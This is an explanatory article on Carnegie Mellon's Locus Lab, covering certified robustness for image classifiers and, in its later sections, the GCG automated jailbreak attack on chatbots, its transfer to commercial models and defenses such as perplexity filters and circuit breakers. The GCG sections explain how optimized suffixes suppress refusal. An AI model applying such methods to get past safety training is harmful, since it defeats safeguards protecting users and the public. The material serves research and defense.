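# Zico Kolter's Locus Lab at Carnegie Mellon: robustness and jailbreak research

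## What is Locus Lab, and what problem did it take up?

Locus Lab is the machine learning research group that J. Zico Kolter leads at Carnegie Mellon University. Its best-known work is on how people can deliberately make AI systems fail. In the late 2010s, Kolter and his students developed methods for proving that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. In 2023, Kolter and three co-authors published GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automatic search for text that gets chatbots to answer requests their developers had trained them to refuse. Kolter has sat on the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since August 2024 and chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model.

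LocusLab's *Welcome to our new blog* (2019) explains that the name stands for "Learning, Optimization, and Control, for Uncertain Systems". By then the name mattered mainly as the label of the group's online code repository.

### Kolter and the group

Kolter earned a bachelor's degree at Georgetown University, finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2010 and spent the next two years as a postdoctoral fellow at MIT, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Zico Kolter*. He joined Carnegie Mellon as an assistant professor in August 2012 and became an associate professor in July 2018. On 15 June 2024 he became the sixth head of its Machine Learning Department, which was founded in 2006. Qualcomm (2025), the chip company whose board he joined in September 2025, gives the start date as July 2024.

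The group's first main application was energy. Carnegie Mellon's profile *Zico Kolter*, from his years as an assistant professor, describes his research as computational approaches to sustainable energy and the machine learning, optimization and control problems that arise there. In 2013 he taught a course on the smart grid. By February 2019 the group listed provably robust deep learning among its recent topics, and from 2023 a growing share of its papers dealt with large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

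Industry has funded a good part of the lab's research. While an assistant professor, Kolter was also Chief Scientist of AI Research at the Pittsburgh office of the Bosch Center for AI, the research arm of the German engineering company. He wrote in *Zico Kolter*, a biography for a conference on learning and control, that the centre funded much of his group's research. Bosch makes fuel injection systems, and in 2020 Kolter, his student Eric Wong and three others published a paper on neural networks that estimate injected fuel quantities with provable limits on their performance. Kolter still lists a post as Chief Expert at Bosch, along with his role as co-founder and Chief Technical Advisor of Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. He was earlier Chief Data Scientist at the software company C3.ai.

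Students led most of the group's best-known papers. Wong was first author of the early work on provable defences. Jeremy Cohen was first author of the 2019 paper on randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer. Andy Zou was first author of the 2023 paper on attacking chatbots and a 2024 paper on circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful content. Matt Fredrikson, another Carnegie Mellon professor, co-wrote both of these papers with Zou and Kolter.

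The lab's membership changes as students graduate. Around 2024, the *Team* page of a student project at Carnegie Mellon University listed Zhili Feng and Yutong He among Kolter's doctoral students. Jeremy Tien, a current doctoral student whom Kolter and Aran Nayebi jointly advise, works on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

### Research outside robustness

The dblp bibliography lists 176 conference papers by J. Zico Kolter up to 2025, and most of those since 2020 are not about attacks. One long-running line of research replaces the fixed formula inside a neural network layer with a problem for the layer to solve. In OptNet (2017), Brandon Amos and Kolter made a layer's output the solution of a small optimization problem, and a network with such a layer learned 4×4 Sudoku from solved puzzles without being given the rules. Po-Wei Wang, Kolter and colleagues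 built SATNet (2019) around logical constraints, and it learned the full 9×9 game. The deep equilibrium models of Shaojie Bai, Kolter and Vladlen Koltun (2019) replace a tall stack of layers with one equation, z = f(z, x), whose solution z is the network's output for the input x. On language modelling, they performed about as well as comparable conventional networks of the time, with up to 88% less memory.

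Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Kolter challenged uniform convergence, a standard theoretical tool for bounding how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. According to LocusLab's *Group Blog*, they found that such bounds may be meaningless for large networks trained in the usual way. The paper won an Outstanding New Directions Paper Award, which Bosch announced as its own researcher's success. In 2021, Cohen, Kolter and colleagues reported that gradient descent, the basic procedure for training networks, typically runs at an "edge of stability". The curvature of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rises to about 2 divided by the step size and hovers there. Classical analysis predicts that training will diverge beyond that point, yet the loss keeps falling over the long run.

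Christina Baek, Kolter and colleagues studied how models perform on data unlike their training data. They found in 2022 that when accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data are linearly related, the rates at which pairs of networks agree on the two kinds of data follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so it can be used to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. Mingjie Sun, Kolter and colleagues showed how to delete half the weights of a large language model with little loss in performance and no retraining. Their method ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the signal it receives, then removes the lowest-ranked weights. Sun and colleagues later found that a few internal values in such models can be 100,000 times larger than the rest. These values stay nearly constant whatever the input and strongly affect the output.

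The most recent of these lines concerns what models take from their training data. Sachin Goyal, Kolter and colleagues found in 2024 that the best way to filter a dataset depends on how long a model will be trained on it, because a small, high-quality selection loses value with repetition. Pratyush Maini, Kolter and colleagues built TOFU, a test of unlearning, which is the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model. They trained models on facts about 200 invented authors, then tried to make the models forget some of those authors. None of the methods they tried worked well. Avi Schwarzschild, Kolter and colleagues proposed defining memorization by the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a passage divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it. A passage with a ratio above 1 counts as memorized. Finding that prompt takes the same kind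 of automatic search as an attack on a chatbot.

The lab also applied its interest in data to safety. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they started removing or rephrasing harmful text during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large set of documents. They kept the data and the interventions the same and started after 0%, 20% or 60% of the text. When models generated answers in the ordinary way, the later starts, which followed an initial phase on safe text only, often produced the most robust models. This advantage was clearest after further training on harmless material. Starting at 0% worked better for models that would be steered towards safe outputs during use, so no single schedule was best.

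A different safeguard protects the model's owner. *Antidistillation sampling*, which Yash Savani, Kolter and colleagues published in 2025, deals with distillation, or training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) builds on that work. The owner shifts the probabilities of the model's words in the ways a copying model is most likely to absorb, and can later detect the trace in the copy. For a trace of the same strength, this method reduces text quality less than a standard watermark that boosts a chosen set of words uniformly.

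### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. A very simple classifier shows how this can happen. Its input is a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results to get a score. The output is "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

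Changing one pixel by 0.03, about 8 of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file, moves the score by only 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel whose weight is positive and brighten every pixel whose weight is negative, so that all 10,000 changes lower the score. The absolute weights add up to 100, so the score falls by 0.03 × 100 = 3. An image that scored 2 now scores −1, and the classifier's label changes from cat to dog, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

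Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.03, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. That factor of 100 is the square root of the number of pixels, so the attacker has a greater advantage on larger images. This difference also explains why a classifier can cope with grainy photographs and still fail under attack. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave this linear account of the problem in 2014. In a deep network the score is not a simple weighted sum, but an attacker can compute how it responds to a small change in each pixel (the gradient) and use those numbers in place of the weights.

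Whether a classifier is robust depends on the threat model, which is the stated set of changes an attacker may make. Most work on images limits the size of the change to some number ε. The L∞ norm measures size by the largest change to any one pixel, which is 0.03 in the example. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is √(10,000 × 0.03²) = 3 in the example. An L∞ limit of 0.03 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.03. An L2 limit of 3 would also let the attacker turn nine pixels from black to white, as long as the other 9,991 stayed the same.

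Neither norm captures changes in lighting or small rotations, which can greatly alter nearly every pixel without changing what the picture shows. Wong and Kolter tried to address this in 2020 by training a generative model on examples of real-world transformations and using it to define the set of allowed changes. A guarantee for one threat model still doesn't cover changes outside it.

### Training against the worst case

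For the cat-and-dog classifier, the worst case follows directly from the weights. No change within the L∞ limit of 0.03 moves the score by more than 3, so any image that scores above 3 or below −3 is safe. This guarantee is called certified robustness, a proof that no change within the threat model alters the model's answer on a given input. The worst case is harder to calculate for deep networks, so researchers often run the best attacks they have and report how often the model still answers correctly, which is called empirical robustness. That figure applies only to the attacks they ran, and a better attack may lower it.

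Kolter and Aleksander Madry of MIT taught the subject in a tutorial at the 2018 NeurIPS conference, one of two NeurIPS tutorials that Kolter, in *Courses*, lists among his teaching materials. They put the aim of robust training into a single formula:

**min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( h(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) ]**

Here xᵢ is one of n training images and yᵢ is its correct label. The network h has weights θ, and the loss ℓ is large when the network's prediction is wrong. In the inner part, the attacker picks the change δᵢ, within the limit ε, that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer part, the developer picks the weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses small. Ordinary training uses the same formula with every δᵢ set to zero.

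The inner maximum is the difficult part. For a linear classifier, the worst attack reduces the margin of a correct answer by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In a deep network, a gradient search finds a damaging change, though perhaps not the worst one, so it gives only a lower bound on the maximum loss. In adversarial training, the developer uses this search to attack the current model at each step, then trains it on the altered images. The resulting model is often much harder to fool, but the training doesn't prove that it is robust. A proof needs an upper bound that the loss cannot exceed, whatever the attacker does within the limit. One can also compute the maximum exactly, but this takes too much computation for large networks.

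### From images to chatbots

The problem reappeared in a different form with language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, some of which contain dangerous information. They then use example conversations and ratings of the model's answers to train it to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. This makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests, but doesn't necessarily remove the dangerous information it learned.

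A jailbreak is an input that makes a chatbot give a response its developer trained it to refuse. In the 2023 work, for example, the researchers could get an answer to a question about how to hot-wire a car by attaching an automatically generated string of text to it. The attacker searches for the input that does the most damage, as in the inner part of the formula, but the threat model puts far fewer limits on the attacker. A user can type almost anything, and text comes in separate pieces that can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.03. The group's work on robustness started with images, where researchers could define a limit on the attacker and try to prove something about every change within it.

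## How can an image classifier be proved robust, and how far does the proof reach?

A proof of robustness has to cover every change to the image that the threat model allows, and there are too many to check one at a time. Locus Lab worked on two alternatives. One calculates limits on what each part of the network can output under those changes. The other treats the network as a black box and counts its answers on many noisy copies of the image.

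### Bounding every layer

Wong and Kolter (2017) took the first approach in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, working with networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. An attacker's change may switch some units on and others off. The number of possible combinations can double with each unit that could be on or off, so computing an exact answer is infeasible for large networks.

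The method starts by bounding each unit's input. If no pixel can change by more than ε, simple arithmetic gives the lowest total ℓ and the highest total u that each unit in the first layer can receive. A unit whose bounds are both positive always passes its input on, and one whose bounds are both negative always outputs zero. Only units whose range includes zero are difficult to handle, because their response bends at zero.

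For these units, Wong and Kolter replaced the bent line with its convex envelope, the smallest convex region that contains it. If a is the unit's input, its output z can be any number that satisfies:

**z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u(a − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)**

For a unit with an input a between −1 and 3, this region is a triangle whose top edge is z = 0.75(a + 1). When a is 0, the true output is 0, but the region includes every value from 0 to 0.75.

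This slack can grow with depth. Suppose a second unit doubles the first unit's output and subtracts 1, so its input lies between −1 and 5. When the first unit's input is 0, the second actually receives −1 and outputs 0. The envelopes, however, allow it to receive 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 and output 5/6 × 1.5 = 1.25. A third unit of the same kind could output 2.25, while the true value is still 0. In a full network, the calculation may therefore include combinations of outputs that no image could produce, and it may fail to certify a safe image. It can't certify an unsafe one, because the true outputs always lie inside the region.

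Wong and Kolter plotted the effect for random networks with four hidden layers. The region fitted the true set of outputs closely at ε = 0.05 and much more loosely at 0.25, because a larger ε means more units could be either on or off. Even so, it was far tighter than the bounds from tracking a separate range for each unit and ignoring how the units are related. In one network, the true value of an output lay between 1.81 and 1.85, but the cruder method gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47.

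The envelopes make every constraint linear, so the worst case becomes a linear program that minimizes the correct class's score minus a rival class's score over the region. If the minimum is positive for every rival, no allowed change can alter the classifier's answer. Solving such a program for every image and every rival would take too long, so Wong and Kolter used its dual, a second optimization problem in which any valid solution, even a poor one, gives a lower bound on the first problem's minimum.

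They showed that the dual has nearly the same structure as the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training. In the dual, a unit that is always on multiplies the signal by 1, one that is always off multiplies it by 0, and one that could be either multiplies it by u/(u − ℓ), which is 0.75 in the example. A single pass gives a guaranteed bound, and the same calculation gives the input ranges for deeper layers.

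The final step is to train the network to minimize the highest loss that the bound permits, instead of the loss on the original images. Training also makes the bound tighter. In the trained network, few units could be either active or inactive under the allowed perturbations, and the dual bound came very close to the exact solution of the linear program.

Wong and Kolter tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their network misclassified 1.80% of the unaltered test images, and they proved that no attack within the limit could raise the error above 5.82%. They also ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that alters the image in small gradient steps while keeping it within the limit. PGD raised the error to 4.11%, so the true worst case lay between 4.11% and 5.82%. The same attack raised the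 error of an ordinarily trained network from 1.07% to 81.68%. The only comparable guarantee at the time, from another group, was an error of at most 35%.

The method didn't extend easily to larger problems. Training the MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. On photographs of house numbers, with a limit of only 0.01, the proven error bound was about 41%. The calculation also needed a pass through the network for every number in the input, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,528 passes.

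### Voting on noisy copies

The second route avoids this calculation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, started with an arbitrary classifier and added random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of its input. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the original classifier returns most often under this noise. Other researchers had already proposed the technique and used it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but their guarantees were weaker than they could have been. Cohen and his co-authors proved the strongest one possible. If the top class has a probability of at least p under noise, and p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change whose L2 norm is smaller than:

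**R = σΦ⁻¹(p)**

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula can be explained by treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. In this example, at least 99% of the cloud is labelled "cat". An attacker's change moves the whole cloud in one direction. The worst possible classifier would have its entire "dog" region on that side, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. To cut off 1% of the original cloud, the boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. If the attacker moves the cloud by 1, about 63% of it is still on the "cat" side. At 1.16, the centre reaches the boundary and the vote is tied. Any other classifier with the same 99% does at least as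 well. p and σ alone can't justify a larger radius, because they don't rule out the flat boundary.

This argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet images. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of the test images for changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5.

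Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the researchers estimated a lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Because the estimate can be wrong, they accepted a chance of up to 0.1% that a certificate was false. The certified radius also grows slowly with more samples, and is only about 4σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

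The third drawback is lower accuracy, because a larger σ allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. Getting an answer without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, although the system declined to answer 12% of the time. An attacker could also make it decline more often without changing the class that would win the full vote.

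### Removing the noise first

An ordinary classifier performs badly on noisy images, so Cohen and his co-authors had to train theirs on them. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by Salman, Sun and colleagues including Kolter, leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a separate noise-removing network in front of it. The certificate still holds because the formula treats the two networks as a single classifier. The denoiser only has to remove random noise, which is a much more familiar problem than detecting or undoing an attack.

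The method raised an existing ImageNet classifier's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% without access to the classifier's internals. Because it can work without that access, Salman and colleagues could also apply it to four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. But a classifier trained on noise from the start reached 52% in the same comparison.

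Better denoisers closed this gap. Diffusion models, which generate images by reversing the gradual addition of noise, are already trained to remove noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, again including Kolter, combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier without further training. They matched the diffusion model's noise setting to σ and ran the model for a single step. Running the full sequence of steps made the classifier less accurate, probably because each step adds fresh noise and destroys information about the original image.

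The table compares the share of ImageNet test images certified at each radius by the original 2019 method, the best of the other methods in their comparison, and the diffusion version.

| L2 radius | Smoothing, 2019 | Best other method | Diffusion denoiser, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

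The improvement is large at small radii and disappears at large ones. It is also partly due to data, since the ready-made models had been trained on more of it than most of their competitors. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) improved results at a larger radius by adding a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model. It certified 53.0% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.5, compared with 36.0% for the best earlier method tested.

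These scores are several years old, and recent work addresses the remaining weaknesses. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) deals with the difference between denoised images and the clean images the classifier was trained on. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula that approximates how noise passes through the network. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the method gives higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and produces certificates nearly ten times faster.

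Researchers still disagree about whether a certificate with a chance of error is good enough. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high where security is critical. It instead limits how quickly a network's output can change as the input changes, which gives certificates with no element of chance for models with up to billions of parameters. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) still judges smoothing better than verification methods on both scale and certified accuracy. *LipNeXt* weakens the argument about scale, since in 2019 model size was the main obstacle to certificates without sampling.

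### Adversarial training and overfitting

Adversarial training gave higher measured robustness than certified methods could guarantee. Its main drawback was the computation needed to run PGD on every training image. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to an older attack that takes only one gradient step. Other researchers had dismissed this attack because models trained with it failed against PGD. The main change was to start the step from a random point within the perturbation limit instead of from the original image.

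Using a single-step attack, the group trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% accuracy under PGD attack, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, in about 6 minutes on one graphics processor. The original PGD training took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the reduction came from a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, both borrowed from a competition in quick training, which cut PGD training to 17.5 minutes. The single-step attack accounts for the remaining factor of about three. On ImageNet, the group's method took 12 hours to reach 43% at a limit of 2/255, compared with 52 hours for the fastest earlier method.

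The experiments also suggested why earlier attempts had failed. When the group started each step from the original image, the finished model scored 85% on ordinary images and 0% under PGD attack. Doubling the size of the random-start step had the same result. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD suddenly drops to zero during training with no sign of the problem in accuracy on ordinary images. They think the model learns to resist only the narrow set of changes that the weak attack produces, such as changes of exactly the maximum size. Regularly testing the model with PGD on a few training images shows when to stop training, and stopping then brought accuracy under PGD back to 39% in the first case.

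In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found a problem they called robust overfitting, which develops more slowly and also occurs when training with the stronger attack, PGD. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least don't get worse, as training continues. When the group trained a network with PGD on CIFAR-10, its error on new images under attack fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end, even as the model kept improving on its training images. On ImageNet, further training of an existing robust model raised the error from 62.7% to 85.5%.

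This finding cast doubt on several years of apparent progress. The reported error of 43.4% for TRADES, a leading newer algorithm, came from a model saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. When they stopped plain PGD training early, with the same network design and the same test attack, the error was 42.3%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent gains from new algorithms. Using test results to choose the stopping point can make the error look too low, so they repeated the experiment using 1,000 held-out images to choose it, and the error rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Of the other remedies they tried, only extra unlabelled data combined with early stopping clearly beat early stopping alone, with an error of 40.2%.

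Researchers now commonly run such tests with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the RobustBench leaderboard publishes the results. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the accuracy of 98 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 limit, published between 2018 and 2024, with that of ordinary classifiers on unaltered images. This matters because a robustness score alone doesn't show how much of that accuracy the developer gave up for it.

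### Outside the norm ball

Moving a picture one pixel to the right is hardly noticeable, but it can exceed both norm limits. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) instead measured changes by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into another.

A Wasserstein attack that could move the equivalent of 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel reduced a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training against this attack raised accuracy under attack to 76% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 80.7%. The attack reduced the accuracy of a model trained for certified L∞ robustness only from 66% to 61%, so some protection carried over in practice. The proof did not extend to Wasserstein changes, however, and Wong and colleagues found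 that existing certification methods gave no useful bound for them and that a guarantee would need new techniques.

The group's *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that doesn't alter the image file. The attacker puts printed stickers on the camera itself, so one pattern affects whatever the camera views. The researchers filmed two objects from different angles and distances, taking 1,000 frames of each, and found that the stickers could fool a standard ImageNet classifier. The marks were visible, but most people would probably take them for dust.

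By 2023 Kolter was openly sceptical about the practical value of this research. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), including Kolter, wrote in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that introduced GCG, that the best defences for image classifiers "are almost never used in practice". They cited randomized smoothing as one of these defences. They gave three reasons: the defences take too much computation, make the model noticeably worse on ordinary inputs, and usually work only against a narrowly defined attack.

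The first two problems have become less severe. Adversarial training no longer has to take days, and certificates need less sampling than before. The classifier in the 2022 diffusion system scored 88.6% on ordinary ImageNet images by itself and 82.8% with the lightest noise, a much smaller loss than in 2019. The heaviest noise still reduced its accuracy to 60%. The third problem is harder to solve with better engineering. Researchers have extended smoothing to other kinds of noise, to changes that come in discrete steps and to systems that label every region of an image, but someone attacking a real system isn't limited to the changes these guarantees cover.

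## What did the 2023 attack show about chatbots, and how well can they be defended?

Robustness proofs for image classifiers depend on a limit to what the attacker may change, and a chatbot's user faces almost no such limit. In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr, Kolter and Matt Fredrikson published GCG, an automatic search for jailbreaks that exploits this freedom. Until then people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand, which took ingenuity and gave unreliable results. Earlier automatic searches had rarely worked against models trained to refuse.

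### How GCG works

GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and adds text, called a suffix, after it. Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that maximizes the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request. A language model writes one small piece of text, or token, at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so once a reply has opened with agreement, an answer is more likely to follow than a refusal. The probability of one particular harmful answer would be a poor target for the search, because many different answers would serve the attacker and each fits only one request.

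An attacker can't change text in tiny steps, as they could an image, so simply following the gradient doesn't work. The attacker can still calculate a gradient, because the model turns every token into numbers, and use it to estimate how much each possible swap would help. The estimate is rough, because the gradient describes only very small changes and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to pick out promising swaps, then runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one that works best and repeats the process.

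An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also tests swaps that the gradient suggests, but it picks one position in the text first and compares only the swaps there. GCG compares swaps across all positions. Zou and colleagues found that this seemingly minor change had a large effect.

The researchers also optimized a single suffix for many requests and several models at once, by adding up the objective over all of them. They used open models, whose weights anyone can download. They wanted the suffix to work on new requests and on commercial chatbots whose internals the attacker can't see.

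### The results in 2023

The group built a benchmark called AdvBench to measure the attack's success. It contains 500 harmful strings, which the attack must make a model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours written as instructions. For the behaviours, the attack succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply, and deciding whether it has done so sometimes requires human judgement.

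In one test, the researchers fitted a suffix to 25 behaviours and tried it on 100 others. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, GCG succeeded on 84% of the new behaviours and AutoPrompt on 35%. Both methods reached 98% against Vicuna-7B. On the harmful strings, GCG succeeded on 57% against Llama 2 and AutoPrompt on 3%.

The transfer results come from tests on 388 requests, using suffixes fitted only to open models. The table gives attack success rates for the request alone, for the best single suffix, and for an attacker who tries several suffixes and needs only one to work.

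| Model | Request alone | Best single suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%. The PaLM-2 figures somewhat favor the attacker because the researchers checked eight replies to each request and counted a success if any one complied.

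Newer models did better, but Zou and colleagues warned against concluding that safety training was solving the problem. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, which made it something like a copy of GPT-3.5, and researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer well from a copy to the original. The search used no such copy of Claude, and Claude's chat interface also seemed to screen messages before the model saw them. To test whether the newer models were really more robust, Zou and colleagues suggested building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether the success rates rose.

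The attack showed that a model can refuse reliably in ordinary use and still be able to produce what it refuses. Zou and colleagues linked this to an existing conjecture that a model will stay open to attack after any training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it.

Before publishing, the researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They expected the examples in the paper to stop working as a result, but were unsure whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness. They published the method in full, reasoning that handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread and that any determined team would eventually have found it.

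### Why a suffix works on other models

Oddly, nonsense text fitted to one model can also affect another. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, including Kolter, looked for the reason in the models' internal states in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models (100 for each of 100 harmful requests) and recorded which suffixes worked on which other requests.

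Their main tool was the refusal direction, which other researchers had identified earlier. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The refusal direction is the average list for harmful requests minus the average list for harmless ones. Adding it to a layer's numbers makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

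Two measurements along this direction predicted success. Requests that produced a weaker refusal signal before a suffix was added were easier to jailbreak, and the suffixes that transferred best were those that pushed the state furthest away from refusal. Changes in other directions mattered less, though how much less depended on the model. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether a suffix carried over from one to the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were fitted to but worked on others.

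Suffixes fitted to Llama 3.2, which was harder to break, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. These findings are correlations in models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, so they may not hold for the largest commercial systems. But they suggest that refusal in these models depends heavily on one internal signal, which an attacker can suppress without knowing it exists.

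### Filtering and rewording

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so a defender can try to detect them. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each token a typical probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. For a string of unrelated fragments, it might be in the thousands.

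Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. All of those requests passed, because the filter detects strange text rather than harmful content. It stopped essentially every GCG attack on five open models. It also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions when it scored the whole text, and 9% when it scored short stretches separately. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one harmless request in ten, and suggested putting flagged messages through a further check.

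The filter worked better than experience with images would suggest. Zou and colleagues had pointed out that attack detectors for image classifiers had always failed, because the attacker could fool the detector and the classifier together. When Jain and colleagues made the search optimise for fluent text as well as agreement, it could not easily do both, and the attack soon did no better than the bare request. They attributed this to the weakness of existing text searches. GCG already needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image, so a defence that requires the attacker to use even more has some value even if it isn't perfect.

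Their second defence had another language model reword each message before the chatbot saw it. A paraphrase should keep the meaning of a normal request but remove the exact tokens that a suffix depends on. Rewording worked well in most settings but sometimes made the chatbot's answers worse, so they recommended it mainly for messages that a filter had already flagged. They also tried to adapt adversarial training from image classifiers to language models and concluded that this was still an open problem.

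### Circuit breakers

Filters and rewording act on the input. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead tried to stop the model from producing harmful answers, whatever the input. They argued that an attacker can word a request in endless ways, but the internal states that lead to harmful output are a smaller target for a defense.

The idea came from representation engineering, which studies and controls a model through its internal states instead of its outputs. Researchers find directions in those states that correspond to something meaningful, such as refusal. They can then measure how strongly a direction is present or change it to alter the model's behaviour. Several of the paper's authors had already worked on a related method for removing hazardous knowledge from models.

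Circuit breaking trains a modified copy of the model against the original, using a loss with two parts:

**L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ · ‖g − g′‖₂**

Here h is the original model's internal state on a harmful text and h′ is the modified model's state on the same text. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If h were (3, 4), for example, training might move h′ to (4, −3), where the cosine is zero and the first part of the loss has no further effect. The new state is then useless for continuing the harmful answer, and the model typically breaks off into incoherent text. The second part of the loss penalizes any difference between g and g′, the corresponding states on harmless conversations. Training starts with all the weight on the first part and ends with equal weight on both.

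For models that already refuse well, the researchers trained on harmful answers with the requests removed. This let the circuit breaker learn to act after refusal had failed, without interfering with refusal itself. They tested two open models on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training. They compared these models with an existing version of Mistral adversarially trained against GCG. MT-Bench tests how well a model follows instructions and is scored out of 10.

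| | GCG success | Average success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.7% | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarially trained | 7.8% | 31.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 11.2% | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.5% | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2.5% | 3.8% | 8.00 |

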